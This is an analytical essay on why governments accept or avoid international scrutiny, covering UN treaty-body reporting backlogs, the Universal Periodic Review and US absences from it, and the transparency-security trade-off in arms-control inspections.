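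Regional patterns also continue after ratification. Creamer and Simmons (2015) found in *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights* that whether a state submits its reports under the torture convention depends heavily on what neighbouring countries do, as well as on its own commitment to human rights and its institutional capacity.

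## What reporting records show about accepted scrutiny

A government that ratifies a treaty owes reports for as long as it remains a party. The ministers who ratified it may be out of office before the first report is due, and few people abroad notice whether the report arrives. Reporting records therefore show how much scrutiny a government still accepts after ratification. These records have become harder to interpret in the last few years because the UN is short of money and its committees cannot examine many of the reports they receive.

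### How a report passes through a committee

Under the torture convention, a state must submit its first report within a year of joining and another at least every four years. Officials collect laws, statistics and case records from the police, courts and prisons. *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Creamer and Simmons 2019) mentions Argentina's 2002 report, which set out investigations of official misconduct province by province. Some reports describe prisoners' food and the size of their cells.

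The Committee against Torture was also the first to use the simplified reporting procedure, in which the committee sends its questions first and the government's answers become the report. One of its members told the United Nations' *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026) that this had made discussions with governments more focused. Other committees have copied the procedure with less success. The Human Rights Committee, for instance, gives governments a year to answer, and they often miss the deadline.

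Campaigners and national human rights institutions (official bodies mostly independent of the government) also submit alternative accounts, known as shadow reports. Creamer and Simmons found that in 49 reviews between 2007 and 2014, the torture committee typically received more than five shadow reports for every state report. Committee members use these reports when they question the government's delegation in person. If a government leaves out beatings in police stations, most of the committee's questions may be about them.

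The committee then publishes its conclusions and recommendations. In 2006, it told the United States that torture was not limited to "prolonged mental harm", the narrower reading the country had set out in its understandings of the convention.

Follow-up consists mostly of more reporting. The torture committee asks governments to report on a few urgent recommendations within about a year and on the rest in their next full report. The committee on racial discrimination tells each government what its next report should cover and when to send it. If that report waits several years for a hearing, the committee sends a short list of newer issues so that the discussion isn't entirely out of date.

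### Reports that states do not send

At the end of 2017, 25 of the 162 parties to the torture convention had never sent a first report, according to Creamer and Simmons. Somalia's was 26 years late. Another 37 parties had at least one later report overdue, which left 100, or 62 per cent, up to date. These figures slightly overstate lateness because they count as overdue some states to which the committee had given new deadlines.

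The women's convention seems to have a much better record. IWRAW Asia Pacific's *Beyond the UN’s walls* counts only ten states with overdue periodic reports in 2025, based on the UN human rights office's compliance figures. But United Nations officials said in June 2026 that the women's committee was still waiting for many reports for which it had already sent out questions. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the compliance figures leave out many of those reports. Overdue counts depend on the date from which lateness is measured, and the simplified procedure has made that date less clear.

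The number of reports received, a simpler measure, has fallen steeply since 2019, according to an automatic transcript of the same meeting. The simplified procedure was supposed to produce more reports, but officials conceded that it arguably had not.

The pandemic probably explains part of the fall in reporting, since committees could barely hold hearings in 2020 and 2021. Long queues for review may also have discouraged governments from reporting. One official asked why a government would submit a report if it knew nobody would review it for four or five years. The worst of the cash shortage began only in 2024, so it cannot have started the decline.

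### Reviews that the UN does not hold

States are at fault when they don't submit reports, but the UN is responsible if a submitted report then waits years for review. By January 2026, 332 reports were awaiting review, according to *UN financial crisis*, a compilation of public data by the campaign group International Service for Human Rights.

The committees reviewed about 145 states in 2024 and 103 in 2025. In June 2026, United Nations officials expected 85 or 86 reviews by the end of the year. The committees would need almost four years to clear the 332 reports at that rate, or a little over two years at the 2024 rate, even if no government sent another one.

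Sources differ on how much meeting time the committees lost in 2025. UN Geneva (2026) reported that the committee on economic and social rights put the loss at over 30 per cent, while UN officials later said 40 per cent. In June, officials put the 2026 loss at 43 per cent. In November, ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026) put it at about 40 per cent, with 51 state reviews postponed. The Human Rights Committee lost a whole session for the second year running. The women's committee held only eight reviews, and the number held by the children's committee fell from 24 in 2024 to 15.

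The disability rights committee is in the worst position. More than 30 parties have never had a first review, and 54 reports were waiting in late 2025, with a delay of nearly five years, according to ISHR. When the committee reviews a report after five years, the description of prisons or schools is out of date and the next report is already due. Campaigners also have to keep their rival reports up to date during the wait, usually without pay.

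The money is missing because governments pay their UN dues late or not at all. By the end of April 2026, they owed about $2.8 billion for the regular budget, according to the Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026). The approved budget for the year was $3.45 billion. One participant at the June meeting said that two countries account for 42 per cent of the regular budget and that it would be wrong to blame every state.

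States are therefore also responsible for the UN's failure, though often not the states whose reports are waiting. The General Assembly changed a long-standing rule in June 2026 to ease the shortage, but Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026) points out that severe funding problems remain. In November, ISHR complained that a draft resolution on the treaty bodies contained no new measures.

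More money alone would not fix the system. Since 2018, the General Assembly has approved meeting time for the committees without approving all the staff they need for it. It also bases each committee's meeting time on the number of reports received over the previous four years, allowing one week for every 2.5 reports. When governments stop reporting, the committee loses meeting time, its backlog does not shrink, and other governments have less reason to report.

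The committees could never have coped if every state had reported on time, so late reporting has in effect kept the system running by hiding how little it could handle. United Nations officials estimated that with the reduced sessions of 2026, the committees would take an average of about 18 years to review every party once, and the slowest would take 22. Even on the 2024 schedule, the average was 12 years. The committee chairs want a fixed cycle of eight years, which is twice the interval in the torture convention.

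Committees can review a state that has sent no report, which should discourage non-reporting, but they did so only once in 2024 and 2025 combined. To encourage late governments to report, the committee on racial discrimination offers the simplified procedure only to those whose reports are long overdue, and officials say that governments that report on time feel penalised.

### Whether reporting reduces torture

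A missed report would hardly matter if reviews changed nothing. To find out whether reviews have an effect, Creamer and Simmons collected records of the reports that 154 parties to the torture convention submitted between 1988 and 2014. Fifty-three of these parties had completed at least three full cycles of reporting and review.

Abuse was measured with scores developed by the political scientist Christopher Fariss. The scores combine information on torture, political killings, disappearances and arbitrary detention, and adjust for human rights monitors becoming stricter over time. A difference of one point equals one standard deviation across all countries and years.

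The effect of review is hard to estimate with an ordinary regression because a government's past treatment of prisoners may affect whether it faces review, and earlier reviews may have changed that treatment. Controlling for past treatment can therefore remove part of the effect, but leaving it out mixes the effect with existing differences in how governments treat prisoners.

To deal with this, Creamer and Simmons first estimated each state's chance of undergoing review in a given year from its wealth, population, institutions, treaty commitments, rights record and previous reviews. They then gave more weight to cases that were unlikely according to this estimate. In the simplest version of the method, a state that underwent review when it had a 25 per cent chance of doing so counts four times (1 ÷ 0.25), and one with an 80 per cent chance counts 1.25 times. After weighting, states with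 and without review should be similar on all the factors used in the estimate.

Each additional review in a state's history was associated with a score 0.235 higher two years later. Argentina's score improved by a similar amount, 0.267, between 2004 and 2005, when President Néstor Kirchner was purging the military and police leadership. The effect of a single review, separate from the state's history, was smaller (0.150) and barely distinguishable from zero, and it disappeared in some versions of the model. Creamer and Simmons had expected this because they think reviews work by repetition, with each round of recommendations more specific than the last and harder for a government to dismiss.

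The result depends on reviewed and unreviewed states differing little in ways the data don't capture. Creamer and Simmons calculated that if reviewed states were better by slightly more than 0.1 for such reasons, the effect would no longer be significant at the 5 per cent level. That is a small difference, since Argentina's score changed by more than twice as much in one year. A new president who reforms the police and clears the overdue reports at the same time could produce this pattern, and controls measured a year earlier would not account for the change of president.

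Parties that had never reported began with better average scores than those that had, but the reporting parties later overtook them. Good performers were therefore evidently not the only ones willing to report. However, states with worse scores also had more room to improve.

### What happens around a report

Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *The Proof Is in the Process*, document four mechanisms, across several treaties, that could link reports to better practice:

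- Elite socialisation affects the officials who write the report and defend it in Geneva. They may absorb the treaty's standards or simply come to dislike giving embarrassing answers.
- Learning and capacity building happen because a ministry has to find out what its prisons and police are doing, often by collecting figures that nobody had put together before.
- Domestic mobilisation comes from campaigners, journalists and legislators, who can use the committee's findings against the government.
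- Law development is the gradual build-up of interpretations, such as the torture committee's reply to the United States, on which lawyers and judges elsewhere can draw.

Only the first of these resembles the socialisation that Goodman and Jinks describe. Mobilisation requires that people can organise without being imprisoned, so Creamer and Simmons expect it to have little effect in stable autocracies. They looked for it in Latin America, where torture has been a serious problem but the press and campaigners have had some freedom. They found media coverage of the reviews and legislative activity around them. This evidence makes the statistical result more believable for that region, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the reviews.

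They also coded the quality of the reports by asking, among other things, whether a government admitted shortcomings and responded to the committee's concerns. Quality has improved over time among the states that report. Democracies and autocracies are about equally likely to report, but democracies are generally candid and autocracies much less so. New democracies are much less likely to report than either, but their reports tend to be exceptionally good.

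Creamer and Simmons argue that even an evasive report can be useful because it gives campaigners a date on which to publish their own version and the committee a chance to ask about it, but this depends on the committee meeting.

### The earlier finding of empty promises

In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) studied government repression from 1976 to 1999 and argued that states often ratified human rights treaties for show. They argued that ratification could even make things worse, because it gave a government some legitimacy and made it harder for others to press it to do more. But they also found that campaigners could use the same promises to improve what governments did, and they called this combination a "paradox of empty promises".

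Guatemala ratified its first global human rights treaty in 1982, during a period of political killings, and had joined all six major treaties by 1992. Abuses there reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

The two studies differ first in what they compare. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui tested the effect of joining treaties, so they counted a state that ratified but never sent a report as fully committed. Creamer and Simmons looked only at states that had already joined the torture convention and compared those with more reviews to those with fewer. Joining could have no effect while repeated review has some. Decoupling would then be most common among states that escape review.

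The studies also cover different periods. The torture convention took effect in 1987, so a founding party that kept to the timetable would have owed reports in 1988, 1992 and 1996. It could hardly have completed more than three reviews before the earlier study's data end. If the benefits build up over several cycles, most would have come too late to be counted.

How the studies measure abuse may matter even more. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui graded states on a fixed scale of repression. Such scales usually rest on annual human rights reports, whose writers have gained better sources and now record abuses they would once have missed or ignored. A country whose police behave the same way in 1978 and 1998 can therefore get a worse grade in 1998. Ratifications rose over the same years, so treaties could appear to be linked to worsening repression even if they did no harm. Creamer and Simmons cite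 research by Fariss, who corrected for the changing standard and found a positive relationship between ratification and compliance.

This casts doubt on the claim that ratification worsens repression. The overdue reports still support the weaker claim that many governments ratify without intending to change anything. Both studies also find that the treaty matters mainly because campaigners and others outside the government use it.

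### Complaints, prison visits and standing invitations

Governments that want to show more commitment can accept scrutiny that does not start from their own reports. About two-thirds of the ICCPR's 175 parties have accepted individual complaints under its Optional Protocol. These governments can expect to lose most cases decided on the merits. At its session in June and July 2025, the Human Rights Committee decided 26 complaints on the merits and found violations in 25, according to the CCPR Centre's *Overview of the 144th session of the Human Rights Committee* (2025). The committee declared another 25 complaints inadmissible or discontinued them.

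The protocol to the torture convention goes further by requiring its parties to let a UN subcommittee visit prisons, police stations and other places of detention, even without warning, and to set up their own independent inspection body. Even so, it had 96 parties by June 2026, according to Child Rights Connect's *38th Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026). That is more than half of the states in the torture convention.

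A standing invitation is a much lighter commitment. A government announces that it will receive any of the UN's independent experts on subjects such as arbitrary detention or freedom of assembly. More than a hundred governments have done this. The invitation requires no ratification, and the government can still put off a visit by not agreeing on dates.

The number of governments that accept surprise prison visits is only a little lower than the number that issue invitations, whereas one would expect a large gap if exposure were the main consideration. This is perhaps because the subcommittee visits so rarely. It used to make eight or nine visits a year but made only four in 2025. At that rate, each of the 96 parties would receive a visit every 24 years, compared with every 11 or 12 years before the cuts. The domestic inspection body is the more immediate burden.

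The shortage has weakened the other forms of scrutiny too. The UN has cut the experts' country visits from two a year for each mandate to one, according to ISHR, and its working group on disappearances made none in 2025. Committees also failed to decide 185 individual complaints that year. The Human Rights Committee warned governments that losing one session leaves nearly eight months without a meeting, and that many people waiting for a decision had already waited years (UN Geneva, 2025).

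These cuts make a government's acceptance of optional scrutiny weaker evidence of its convictions. A state that accepts prison visits today takes less risk than one that accepted them ten years ago. Cole found that states with better records were quicker to accept the complaints procedure, but that was in a period when the procedure was more likely to reach a result.

### Why reports come late and thin

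The view that states make these commitments because breaking them has few consequences explains more of this record than weak capacity or fading peer pressure, mainly because governments risk so little by staying silent. It best explains why some reports disclose little. Autocracies report about as often as democracies but admit much less, as one would expect of governments that want credit for taking part without revealing anything. A staff shortage might lead to short reports or poor statistics, but it would not by itself make a ministry leave out abuses it knows about.

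Capacity matters more for late reports. Somalia had no effective central government for much of the time that its first torture report was overdue. States with a national human rights institution are more likely to report, though having one may reflect commitment as well as competence. The simplified procedure was meant to reduce the work of reporting but did not bring in more reports. It is a weak test of whether capacity matters, because committees offered it unevenly. In 2025, the UN programme that trains officials to write reports received as little as 13 per cent of its allotted budget.

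Pakistan caught up on its overdue reports around the time of an EU monitoring visit, which suggests that capacity and incentives together affect when states report. Its officials could evidently produce the reports once they had a reason to hurry. When being late has no consequences, even a modest amount of work is enough to make officials put a report off.

Peer pressure is the most likely of the three to have changed since 2019. States tend to report when their neighbours do, so a fall in reporting that began with the pandemic could deepen as governments saw others miss deadlines. The queues would have much the same effect, though. Comparing committees could help separate the two explanations, because the torture committee has largely kept up with its simplified procedure while the disability committee is years behind. If reports to both fell equally, the queues would be a less convincing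 explanation.

New democracies report rarely but frankly, which does not fit well with the view that states accept review because their promises carry few consequences. Creamer and Simmons suggest that these governments face active campaigners who will read the report closely, so they wait until they are ready for the argument that follows. Officials' inexperience may also contribute to the delay, but a government that expected nobody to care about its report could have submitted a bland one on time.

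## Review by other governments: the UN's Universal Periodic Review

In the Universal Periodic Review, UN members question one another about human rights. No country has yet missed a full cycle, according to Arab News' *Dozens of NGOs demand US return to UN rights review*. Parties to the torture convention, by contrast, often fall years behind on their reports. All 192 states due for review in the first cycle, from 2008 to 2011, took part, and two more cycles have ended since. The United States may become the first to miss a full cycle, because it has stayed away twice and the fourth cycle ends in 2027.

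### How a review runs

Three times a year, a working group of the UN Human Rights Council meets in Geneva to examine about fifteen states, in an order drawn by lot. The Council has 47 member governments, but any UN member can speak. The state under review sends a report on itself beforehand. Campaigners can send papers too, though only governments speak in the session. The reviewed state has 70 minutes and the others share 140, so if seventy of them want to speak, each gets two minutes.

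During the review, other governments make recommendations, such as abolishing the death penalty. Three governments chosen by lot compile these into a report. The reviewed state then says which recommendations it supports and which it "notes", meaning that it declines them. The full Human Rights Council adopts the outcome some months later, and the state's next review begins about four and a half years after that.

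Declining a recommendation causes little fuss. At Eritrea's review in 2019, Austria, Australia and Latvia asked it to ratify the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court. UPR Info (2019), a non-profit organisation that tracks the reviews, lists all three requests as "noted", meaning Eritrea did not accept them. The UN Human Rights Council (2019) adopted the outcome of the review without a vote and included Eritrea's views in it.

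Governments accept most of the recommendations they receive. In the November 2025 session, 13 states received 2,967 recommendations and accepted 2,353 of them, or 79 per cent, according to UPR Info's *The UPR Adoptions at the 61st Session of the HRC* (2026). But acceptance depends heavily on what a recommendation would require. The political scientists Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten analysed 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions, which covered the whole first cycle and 112 reviews from the second. States accepted 96 per cent of recommendations that contained praise or required very little, 84 per cent of those that called for action in general terms, and 56 per cent of those that called for a change in the state's behaviour.

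Governments don't always carry out the recommendations they accept. In a 2014 count, UPR Info found that they had at least partly carried out 48 per cent of accepted recommendations within two and a half years, compared with 19 per cent of those they had not accepted. Some of that gap is probably a selection effect, since governments readily accept recommendations they already meant to carry out.

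### Why attendance is easy to accept

The Council reviews every state in turn, so no government has to wonder why it was chosen. The commission that the Council replaced in 2006 chose which states to examine, and Secretary-General Kofi Annan complained that states joined it to protect themselves from criticism or to criticize others. In 2019, Iraq praised the review for its neutrality and non-selectivity (UN Geneva, 2019).

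The reviewing governments have human rights records of their own, but Terman and Voeten found no sign that states facing review in the same year made milder recommendations. The absence of experts reassures governments more than any leniency from other states does. Diplomats rarely bring new evidence of abuse, whereas a treaty body's experts can spend a session on what happened in one police station. A government can also use other states' reviews to retaliate against its critics, as North Korea does, and North Korea is harsher on states that are politically distant from it.

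Recommendations are not binding, and a state can decline as many as it likes. States are subject to the review without having to ratify it. The United States voted against the resolution that created the Human Rights Council and was still scheduled for review. A government can stay out of a treaty by doing nothing, but to stay out of this review it has to be absent on a fixed date, in view of other diplomats.

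### Friends and adversaries as reviewers

Terman and Voeten examined whether governments base their reviews on a state's human rights record or on their relationship with that state. Using 58,224 pairs of a reviewed state and a possible reviewer, they first estimated whether the reviewer spoke at all, which happened in a quarter of cases. They then estimated how demanding its recommendations were on average, on a scale from 1 (praise or a very small request) to 3 (a change in behaviour). The two steps need to be taken together because a state's friends are more likely to speak.

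In a second analysis, they estimated how likely the reviewed state was to accept each recommendation, controlling for its topic, how much it demanded, and lasting differences between countries. They measured political closeness by how similarly two governments vote in the UN General Assembly.

| Tie between the two governments | Effect on what the reviewer asks | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
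| Votes one standard deviation closer | 0.13 milder | 6 points more likely |
| Military alliance | 0.04 milder | More likely, but only if the model omits voting |
| Reviewer buys arms from the reviewed state | 0.09 milder | None predicted |
| Reviewer sells arms to the reviewed state | No clear effect | More likely |
| Reviewer gives aid to the reviewed state | About 0.06 milder for each tenth of the reviewer's aid | Unreliable |

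Tunisia's 2008 review, under Ben Ali, was an extreme case of the first pattern. More than 50 of the 64 governments that spoke congratulated Tunisia. Japan, which gave it aid, called it a model of democracy, and France did not raise torture or free expression. But friends do sometimes criticise each other. Military allies made each other 1,454 recommendations of the most demanding kind.

When a recommendation is demanding, the advantage of political closeness rises from six percentage points to eight. That is still small compared with the 28-point drop in acceptance between general requests and demanding ones, so the content of a request seems to matter a good deal more than which government makes it.

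In *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021), Terman and Byun found that governments tend to raise sensitive issues with adversaries and safer ones with friends. The earlier study accounted for this by sorting recommendations into eight topics, but a topic such as physical integrity includes requests both to investigate one death in custody and to disband a security service. If friends mostly make the first kind of request, some of the six points are due to easier requests rather than friendship.

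Terman and Voeten conclude that states listen to friends to protect valuable relationships, and that the review therefore does not work by socialisation. I don't think their results can rule out socialisation, because one form of it, acculturation, also predicts that officials care most about governments they want to associate with.

Arms suppliers' influence fits the material explanation better, since a supplier can stop deliveries. But donors can stop payments too, yet their recommendations have no reliable advantage.

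The governments with the most influence over a state are reluctant to use it. Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* that friends are more effective critics than adversaries, whose quick condemnation often provokes a backlash, but that friends hesitate to impose anything that hurts. A state with many friends can therefore expect a fairly mild review.

### Israel's absence and return

Israel did not appear for its review in early 2013. The UN Human Rights Council adopted a decision on "non-cooperation" without a vote (*Non-cooperation of a State under review with the Universal Periodic Review Mechanism*, 2013). Israel underwent the review ten months after its absence.

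This sequence is consistent with peer pressure, but it would look the same if Israel had returned to the review in exchange for something. Terman and Voeten's results suggest that the Council's formal decision mattered less than whatever Israel's close partners, above all the United States, told it in private. Records of those conversations would be better evidence of why Israel returned than the dates are.

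### The United States stays away

During Donald Trump's first term, the United States left the Council but kept taking part in the review, as the advocacy group C-Fam notes in *U.S. Disengages from UN Human Rights System*. In his second term, it stopped reviewing other countries on inauguration day, sent no report on itself, and left its seats in Geneva empty on 7 November 2025. The US mission said that known violators used the UN to "shield themselves from scrutiny" and accused the organisation of bias against Israel, according to Weekly Echo's *US Refuses To Take Part In UN Review*.

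The Council responded much as it had to Israel. Its decision called on the United States to resume cooperation, asked the Council's president to encourage it to do so and report back, and moved the review to 2026, according to the United Nations transcript of the meeting. Cuba's delegate, whose criticism Washington could easily ignore, said the United States was plainly "afraid of the result", as Kyiv Post's *US Fails to Appear for Its Mandatory UN Rights Review* reported.

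The United States again stayed away from its review on 10 November 2026, and the discussion did not take place. "We give no credibility to the agency," a State Department spokesperson said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UN body agrees to postpone review of U.S. rights record* (2026). Fakti's *UN postpones review of human rights in the US* reported that the department also argued that taking part would amount to supporting the Council's work. Campaigners had sent in nearly 200 submissions for the discussion.

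The Council again decided without a vote, this time regretting "continued non-cooperation", and offered a third date between 18 and 29 January 2027. Outlook India's *Trump Administration Boycotts UN Human Rights Review, US Assessment Delayed* reported that the Dutch envoy, speaking for the EU, regretted the US absence and said that all states are subject to scrutiny. Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) called for consequences, but the Council asked its president to continue diplomatic efforts, according to RTTNews' *US Declines To Take Part In UN Human Rights Review* (2026).

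The Human Rights Council has few ways to make a state take part in its review. Its rules do not let a review go ahead without the state concerned, so a government can block its own review by not attending.

### Strong pressure or a low price

Nicaragua is the best evidence that the burden of a review affects whether states accept it, because the same government faced both kinds of review at about the same time. It refused to cooperate with the expert committees on women's rights and disability and questioned the legitimacy of the whole treaty body system, according to a 2025 draft resolution of the UN Human Rights Council. Yet it sent a report for the Universal Periodic Review and took part in November 2024. It evidently found review by other governments easier to accept than review by experts.

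According to GCHRAGD's *Adoption of UPR Outcomes* (2025), Nicaragua's foreign minister wrote on 27 February 2025 that the country was leaving the Human Rights Council and everything linked to it, and its delegation was absent a month later when the Council was due to adopt the outcome of Nicaragua's review. The Council has since postponed the matter three times, according to ISHR's *Human Rights Council must urgently address persistent non-cooperation with the UPR* (2026).

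But the low burden only explains why governments don't mind attending, not why some send a dozen or more officials to Geneva when they could stay home. A plausible reason is that missing this review would be embarrassing, because an absence makes the news, while a late treaty report is just one of many.

The attendance figures do not show how strong that embarrassment is, because attending requires so little of a government that even mild embarrassment would be enough to produce full attendance. The 56 per cent acceptance rate for demanding recommendations is better evidence of the limits of peer pressure, though even accepting one of those commits a government to little.

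The United States was powerful enough to bear the consequences of refusing review, but that can't explain the timing, since it was also powerful when the first Trump administration took part. Its leaders' attitude to the review had changed. Officials who call the Council "irredeemable" have little reason to fear its disapproval, so the refusal is compatible with acculturation, though it also shows that a change of government can remove the pressure.

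### Whether others will follow

Eric Tistounet, a former secretary of the Council, told the Associated Press that the absence of the predominant power, the United States, could damage the review's credibility. So far, other governments have continued to take part. The 13 other states in the November 2025 session, including Belarus and Libya, all gave their final responses the following March, although they could have skipped that stage as Nicaragua did. Press accounts of the second American absence mention no new boycott by other states.

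But a year is too short to settle this. Only about forty states come up for review in that time, so most governments have not yet had to choose whether to take part. If more of them stay away, each absence will attract less attention, the reverse of Simmons's argument about holdouts.

A small state that depends on aid can't assume it would get away with what the United States does. But other governments can see that the Council has been just as patient with Nicaragua, which is neither rich nor powerful. They can also see that Israel's absence in 2013 didn't lead many others to stay away, perhaps because Israel came back before the cycle ended.

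The American withdrawal may weaken the review even if every other state keeps attending. The United States sells arms to many governments, and Terman and Voeten found that states are more likely to accept recommendations from states that supply them with arms. Since January 2025, those governments have had one fewer reviewer whose criticism they had reason to take seriously.

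## Why rivals rarely let each other inspect their weapons

An inspector who walks through a missile base may learn how to attack it, a risk states don't face when their diplomats answer questions about prisons in Geneva. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this transparency-security trade-off is the main reason rivals keep arming when both would save money by stopping. Other theories blame fear of secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can remove that fear at any time by giving the other side enough access, so the question is why states refuse.

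### How the model works

In one model, two states bargain over how to divide something they both want. One (the arming state) could build new weapons, and the other (the monitoring state) watches it. In each round, the monitoring state either makes an offer or takes costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If it makes an offer, the arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. The arming state can then pay for a weapons programme, which may or may not succeed in that round. Before the next round, the monitoring state may detect or miss an existing programme, but it never has a false alarm.

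Letting inspectors in makes violations more likely to be detected, but it also changes how the two states would fare in a war or an arms race. Inspectors can recruit agents, identify targets or discover that tanks don't work. In the model, what they learn never helps the inspected state, because a government with impressive hidden strengths would already have revealed them.

In an arms control deal, one state holds back from arming while another monitors it and rewards it with better offers, which stop if the monitored state is caught cheating. Coe and Vaynman call a deal "closed" if it relies only on the monitoring state's own spies and satellites, and "open" if it adds inspections or other cooperation. Either kind is possible only if peace is valuable enough that both states do at least as well by keeping the deal as by breaking it. The monitoring state could break it by attacking or arming,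 using whatever it has learned. The monitored state could cheat while inspectors are there, or expel them and then arm.

Inspections reveal more than whether a state is arming. A deal therefore needs enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements. If inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, two rivals could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would gain no more than it would by arming without a deal, and keeping the deal would save both sides the expense of arming.

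### An example with numbers

Suppose that lasting peace is worth 100 in total to the two states, and that each values a payoff one round later at 90 per cent of the same payoff today. An arms race would destroy 10, leaving the monitoring state with 60 and the arming state with 30. A weapons programme costs 2 per round and has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, after which the arming state's position is worth 80. Let t be the chance of detecting a programme that has not yet succeeded, and p what the arming state is left with if it gets caught. To prevent secret cheating, the deal must be worth some amount v to the arming state such that

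0.9v ≥ −2 + 0.9[0.1 × 80 + 0.9(tp + (1 − t)v)].

The left side is the value of complying, and the right side is the value of cheating for one round. A state that cheats loses 2 and has a one in ten chance of winning 80. Otherwise, it either gets caught and receives p or escapes and keeps v.

With satellites alone, t is 0.1 and p is 30, so v must be at least 44.6. The monitoring state needs at least 60, so the two minimums total 104.6, which is more than 100.

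Now suppose that limited inspections raise t to 0.5. What the inspectors learn also shifts the arms race payoffs to 63 for the monitoring state and 27 for the other. A v of 32.6 is enough to prevent secret cheating. But the arming state could also expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 30 − 2/0.9 = 32.8, so it needs at least 32.8 to accept a deal. Adding the monitoring state's 63 gives a total of 95.8, so a deal is possible.

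Finally, suppose inspectors may go anywhere. They detect 90 per cent of programmes, but what they learn changes the arms race payoffs to 72 and 18.

| Access | Chance of detection | Monitoring state needs | Arming state needs | Total | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 10% | 60 | 44.6 | 104.6 | No |
| Limited inspections | 50% | 63 | 32.8 | 95.8 | Yes |
| Inspections anywhere | 90% | 72 | 32.8 | 104.8 | No |

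Giving inspectors more access makes the deal possible up to a point, but too much makes it fail. If inspections at any site had revealed only the weapons programme, the total would have been about 93 and the deal would have survived.

In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can each arm and inspect the other. A deal must then be safe for both. If inspections would expose one state too much, the deal fails even if that state can inspect its rival in return.

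### Iraq after the Gulf War

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. Senior American officials concluded that it had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors mainly to protect himself. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

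The places inspectors most needed to see were also the ones that mattered most for Saddam Hussein's survival. His Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting him. His palaces were large enough to conceal a laboratory, and he lived in them. On captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites.

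American intelligence could not uncover Iraq's hidden weapons programmes without inspectors. It had missed much of the nuclear programme before the Gulf War, and evidence of what Iraq was still concealing emerged only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

The evidence explains Iraq's obstruction well. Coe and Vaynman's further claim that there would have been no war without the trade-off is harder to accept, because a government that wanted Saddam gone might have kept trying to remove him after a clean inspection report. The Iraqi case is also weak evidence about reciprocity, because the Security Council imposed the inspectors on a defeated country that had no right to inspect anyone in return.

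### Battleships and bombers between the wars

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in open shipyards, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one soon enough "from one source or another". The Washington and London naval treaties therefore did not provide for inspections.

Aircraft and soldiers were much harder to count. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspections could have dealt with this, as the Allies had shown by supervising Germany's disarmament after 1918. France insisted that any wider agreement include inspections, but Britain refused.

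Governments fear that inspection would reveal their weaknesses to rivals. In British papers from 1932 and 1933, the Admiralty warned that stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and that this was acceptable only while other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

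The American worry fits the model neatly, but the British one less so. British ministers feared that inspections would show France, a friendly power, that Britain could not keep its promise under the Locarno treaty to help defend France against Germany. Inspections can evidently damage a state's alliances as well as its position against an enemy.

Another possible explanation is that governments wanted to limit offensive weapons but not defensive ones. Coe and Vaynman found little support for this in the conference transcripts and internal British and American discussions they read. Each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

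### The superpowers and their satellites

In 1951, the CIA assessed a proposed census of American and Soviet forces. It wrote that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would also expose more American secrets. The agency also tried to work out which side would learn more from what inspectors picked up incidentally, such as the quality of training and the state of the economy.

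For most of the Cold War, the United States asked for inspections and the Soviet Union refused them. American officials sometimes proposed inspections that they would have considered unsafe at home, because they expected Moscow to refuse and take the blame. Public offers are therefore poor evidence of what a government would have accepted.

Two similar negotiations show how satellites reduced the need for inspections. In 1964, the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers on both sides, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected inspections, and American officials privately decided that they did not want them in their own production plants either. SALT I, the arms agreement of 1972, required no inspections. By then the United States could count missile silos and submarines from space, so the negotiators limited those instead of the missiles themselves.

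Satellites probably explain much of this. But a freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, so Moscow had another good reason to refuse.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, and they infer that the trade-off explains a substantial share of all failures to control arms. But that figure measures the size of those races, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

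### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect explosions in the air from far away, but they could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and Britain wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

The Soviet Union accepted that inspection visits could provide useful information but had long argued that they should be voluntary. It said compulsory visits would amount to espionage because they would collect information unrelated to testing. A 1963 American government paper, which Coe and Vaynman cite, treated the military part of this concern as serious because visitors might identify targets. It added that Soviet leaders disliked having any authority on their territory that they did not control.

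By then Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, 2026). Both numbers reflected political judgments about how much uncertainty a government would tolerate, not seismologists' calculations.

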